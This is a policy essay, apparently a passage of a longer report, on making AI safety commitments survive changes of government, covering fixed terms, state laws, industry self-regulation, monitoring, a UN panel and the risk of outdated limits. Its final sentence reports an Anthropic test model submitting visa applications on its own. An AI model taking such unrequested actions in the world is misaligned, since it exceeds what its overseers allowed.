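A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, looks after the Accord. It formally began work on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, will build a system through which companies warn the government of breaches and hacks. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting. The planned system could also help the US government report incidents to China through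 the channel the two countries have discussed, by alerting it to incidents it might otherwise miss.

All of this depends on one president. The next one takes office less than 28 months after the signing and could end the Accord just by losing interest in it.

One precedent is the set of voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to Biden's White House in three rounds between July 2023 and July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored how well the companies had kept them. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, averaged 74.4% and the other ten averaged 40.7%, for an overall average of about 53%. The forum had published technical guidance partly to help its members comply, which may have raised their scores. It is just as plausible that companies that care more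 about safety are more likely to join. Debre and Dijkstra faced the same problem with large secretariats.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have now signed all three documents, the one for Biden, the one at Seoul and the one for Trump. Nvidia had signed the one for Biden and xAI the one at Seoul, so all six companies in the Accord had made similar promises before.

### Fixed terms and ways out

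The simplest way to improve the odds that a commitment survives a change of government is to make it for a shorter time. Koremenos has argued that a fixed term suits governments that share a goal but do not know how an agreement's costs and benefits will turn out, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted a permanent treaty, but Italy, West Germany and others did not want to give up nuclear weapons permanently on terms they could not yet judge. The compromise was to hold a conference after 25 years to decide how long to extend the treaty. By the time the conference met in 1995, the United States had changed president five times since the treaty came into force, and the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

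The treaty also lets a party leave with three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003. Having to give reasons in public seems to have deterred withdrawals, though most parties also had little wish to leave.

For AI, the closest recent proposal is *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which examines when an agreement that limits advanced AI should end. It compares possible exit conditions by criteria such as whether other parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have worked in earlier treaties. If an agreement ended only when a condition was met, for instance that developers had shown they can control a certain class of model, it would not come up for renewal just because a set date had arrived or an election had taken place.

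The argument is weaker where it depends on what governments believe. The paper assumes that signatories consider the risk from AI comparable to the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s, and that governments that strongly believe in the danger will care less about sovereignty and verification. It cites a 2023 statement on AI risk signed by leading AI figures from the United States and China, but those people do not run governments. Even if two presidents shared the belief when they signed an agreement, one of their successors might not, and would then care a great deal about sovereignty and verification.

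Renewal dates can also create the stall they are meant to prevent, as the one in GPAI's hosting memorandum nearly did. Suppose two governments sign for five years at a time, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing to each renewal. Lasting 15 years takes two renewals by both, and the chance of that is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The drafters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem by requiring the 1995 conference to extend the treaty, either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. An AI agreement could similarly continue unless its members vote to change it.

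### Duties that bind companies

The Seoul promises have had their clearest effect in domestic law, the most durable of the legal bases compared earlier. According to GovAI, company safety frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

Laws like these need no joint body. If the EU and California each require a developer to report serious incidents, each law depends on only one jurisdiction, and a change of government in one place leaves the other law in force. In the example above, depending on only one jurisdiction is enough to raise the chance of survival from 55% to 74%. Companies also have a commercial reason to obey the laws of any large market they want to sell in.

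The laws' weakness is that they rely on the companies' own texts. A law that makes a company follow its framework does not stop the company from publishing a weaker one, as Anthropic did voluntarily in February 2026. Vague promises also stay vague when they become legal duties, so a prosecutor would struggle with the same wording that Stelling and colleagues did. To fix this, legislators would have to write the thresholds themselves, work that governments promised at Seoul but have not done.

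State AI laws in the United States also offer less protection than they appear to. Duball reports that members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override them, and one successful vote would remove the California and New York duties together. In the meantime, courts are one of the few places where a company can face consequences whoever is president. For example, a class action over the Hugging Face break-in accuses OpenAI of violating California's law on computer access.

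Companies could also police one another under rules that stay in force when ministers change. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency expects the task force to let the six companies set up a self-regulatory organisation. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, oversaw that authority when he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI organisation would set safety specifications and procedures for responding to incidents.

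Such an organisation would have its own staff, members and fees, so it could keep working when a president loses interest. The article also recommends that it quickly set up a forum for allies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Foreign agencies could then raise problems there regardless of who was in the White House.

The article acknowledges that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and judge their own compliance. It suggests adding members from banking, health care, government laboratories and public-interest groups, and a government overseer to whom they could complain. But the finance regulator's strength comes mainly from federal securities law rather than its board. Brokers who deal with the public must belong to it, and the commission can overrule it. Without such a law, any company could leave an AI organisation, and the president would appoint its overseer.

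### Checks that need no goodwill

A commitment is easier to sustain if others can see when someone breaks it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles by satellite, which didn't require the other's permission, and in 1972 they agreed not to interfere with the satellites. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, inspectors could not visit, but satellite monitoring continued.

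Some checks on AI companies already happen without any minister's permission. METR counted the companies' published frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues scored them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes expanding such checks in stages. Monitors would first check whether a company has published what it promised, which is the easiest question to answer, and then whether it notified the authorities before releasing a model and gave outside assessors access. The later stages draw on the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor nuclear plants.

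According to the proposal, monitors would not be overwhelmed, because most of the important changes come in big jumps every one or two years. If developers release major models more often than that, monitors will need more staff or more automation.

The publication checks would have exposed the eight missing frameworks immediately, but they cannot show whether a framework is any good or whether a company follows it when unobserved. Checking that requires giving an assessor access. Satellites are less useful here than they were with missiles, because a photograph of a data centre can show its size and cooling equipment but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one researcher at a leading AI company said that getting people to verify that they follow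 such rules would be "a nightmare".

Checks that don't depend on governments' goodwill therefore cover publication and construction reasonably well, but they hardly cover what happens inside the building. An agreement that depends on knowing what happens inside still needs governments that want to cooperate every year it is in force.

### A home in a permanent organisation

The July 2025 monitoring proposal also recommends a permanent secretariat for the AI summits, which would carry work from one host to the next and ask companies whether they were keeping their Seoul commitments. This would fill a gap, since no office was responsible for writing to the eight companies that had failed to publish anything.

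The United Nations could offer a more permanent home than any group of summit hosts. In August 2025, the General Assembly decided to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio now co-chairs. Its members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and publish annual reports on what is known about AI's risks and benefits, which may inform policy but not prescribe it.

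No single government can stall the panel by staying away, so it has no essential members in the formula's terms. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, has one, which is Britain. If governments ever agreed on a threshold for models, the panel would be a sensible place to keep a public record of whether any had reached it.

A commitment moved to the UN still depends on the same governments, though. A limit on training would achieve little without the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. The UN panel also has no power to test models or enter data centres. An agency modelled on the IAEA would need both powers, and its founders would have to persuade the US government, which rejects global governance of AI and objected even to a panel that only writes reports.

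The panel may still matter to a later US government. If Trump's successor wants to rejoin a common discussion of AI risk, one will already be under way, and by the mid-2030s the panel will have published ten years of reports.

### The danger of locking in mistakes

Many people who work on AI would rather not have durable rules, because the technology changes quickly and a rule that lasts through several governments will be based on outdated knowledge. In the interview study, researchers were divided over red lines, which are thresholds that trigger a large response from developers or governments. One warned that setting them too early "could handicap beneficial development". Another pointed out that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the abstract danger that motivated it.

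There is evidence that AI commitments can become outdated quickly. A US House of Representatives task force published principles for AI legislation in December 2024, and by September 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson described them as "rendered obsolete". If ministers had set thresholds on time in February 2025, they would have based them on the models of 2024.

An AI safety commitment can have a durable procedure and numbers that are easy to change. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, works this way. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered by the treaty with a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bind everyone without further ratification. In 1990 they replaced a plan to halve the use of the main chemicals with a plan to end it. Similarly, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used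 more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and the Commission can change that number without a new law.

The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging example, but not a close match for AI. Scientists could measure the ozone layer, and industry had substitutes for the chemicals. There is no agreed measure of AI's danger, so members of a similar body would argue about whether a limit was out of date as well as what should replace it. If that body stalled, the last agreed limit would stay in force. Supporters of strict limits might welcome that, but developers held to an obsolete limit would not.

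A second reply is that the two kinds of mistake are unequal. Governments can lift a limit that turns out to be too strict, losing some years of progress, but a developer's loss of control over a dangerous model may be irreversible. This argument is strong for anyone who thinks such a loss of control is reasonably likely. Those who think it very unlikely will reply that losing years of progress is also serious, since AI could have found new medicines in that time, and that governments seldom lift restrictions promptly. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how likely a catastrophe is, and better drafting cannot settle it.

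Crude rules also have defenders. One former researcher at a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A simple rule will sometimes stop a harmless model, but a new minister or chief executive cannot easily justify ignoring it. The flexible approach that replaced Anthropic's pledge to pause depends much more on the judgement of whoever is in charge.

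So far, AI promises have not lasted long enough. The strictest company pledge lasted less than two and a half years, and the governments never set their thresholds, so there has been nothing to lock in. This suggests that the risk of making promises permanent too early is still some way off. The objection could still hold for strong promises, since weak ones are little evidence of what strong ones would do.

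The objection also applies more to limits than to reporting duties, because a mistaken threshold or limit on training can stop useful work, while a mistaken reporting duty mostly creates paperwork. Governments could reasonably make reporting and inspection permanent and give limits a fixed term that renews by default. Even a reporting duty can go out of date if it lists incidents too narrowly. The first case before Trump's task force involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, an incident few officials drafting a list in 2024 would have thought to include.
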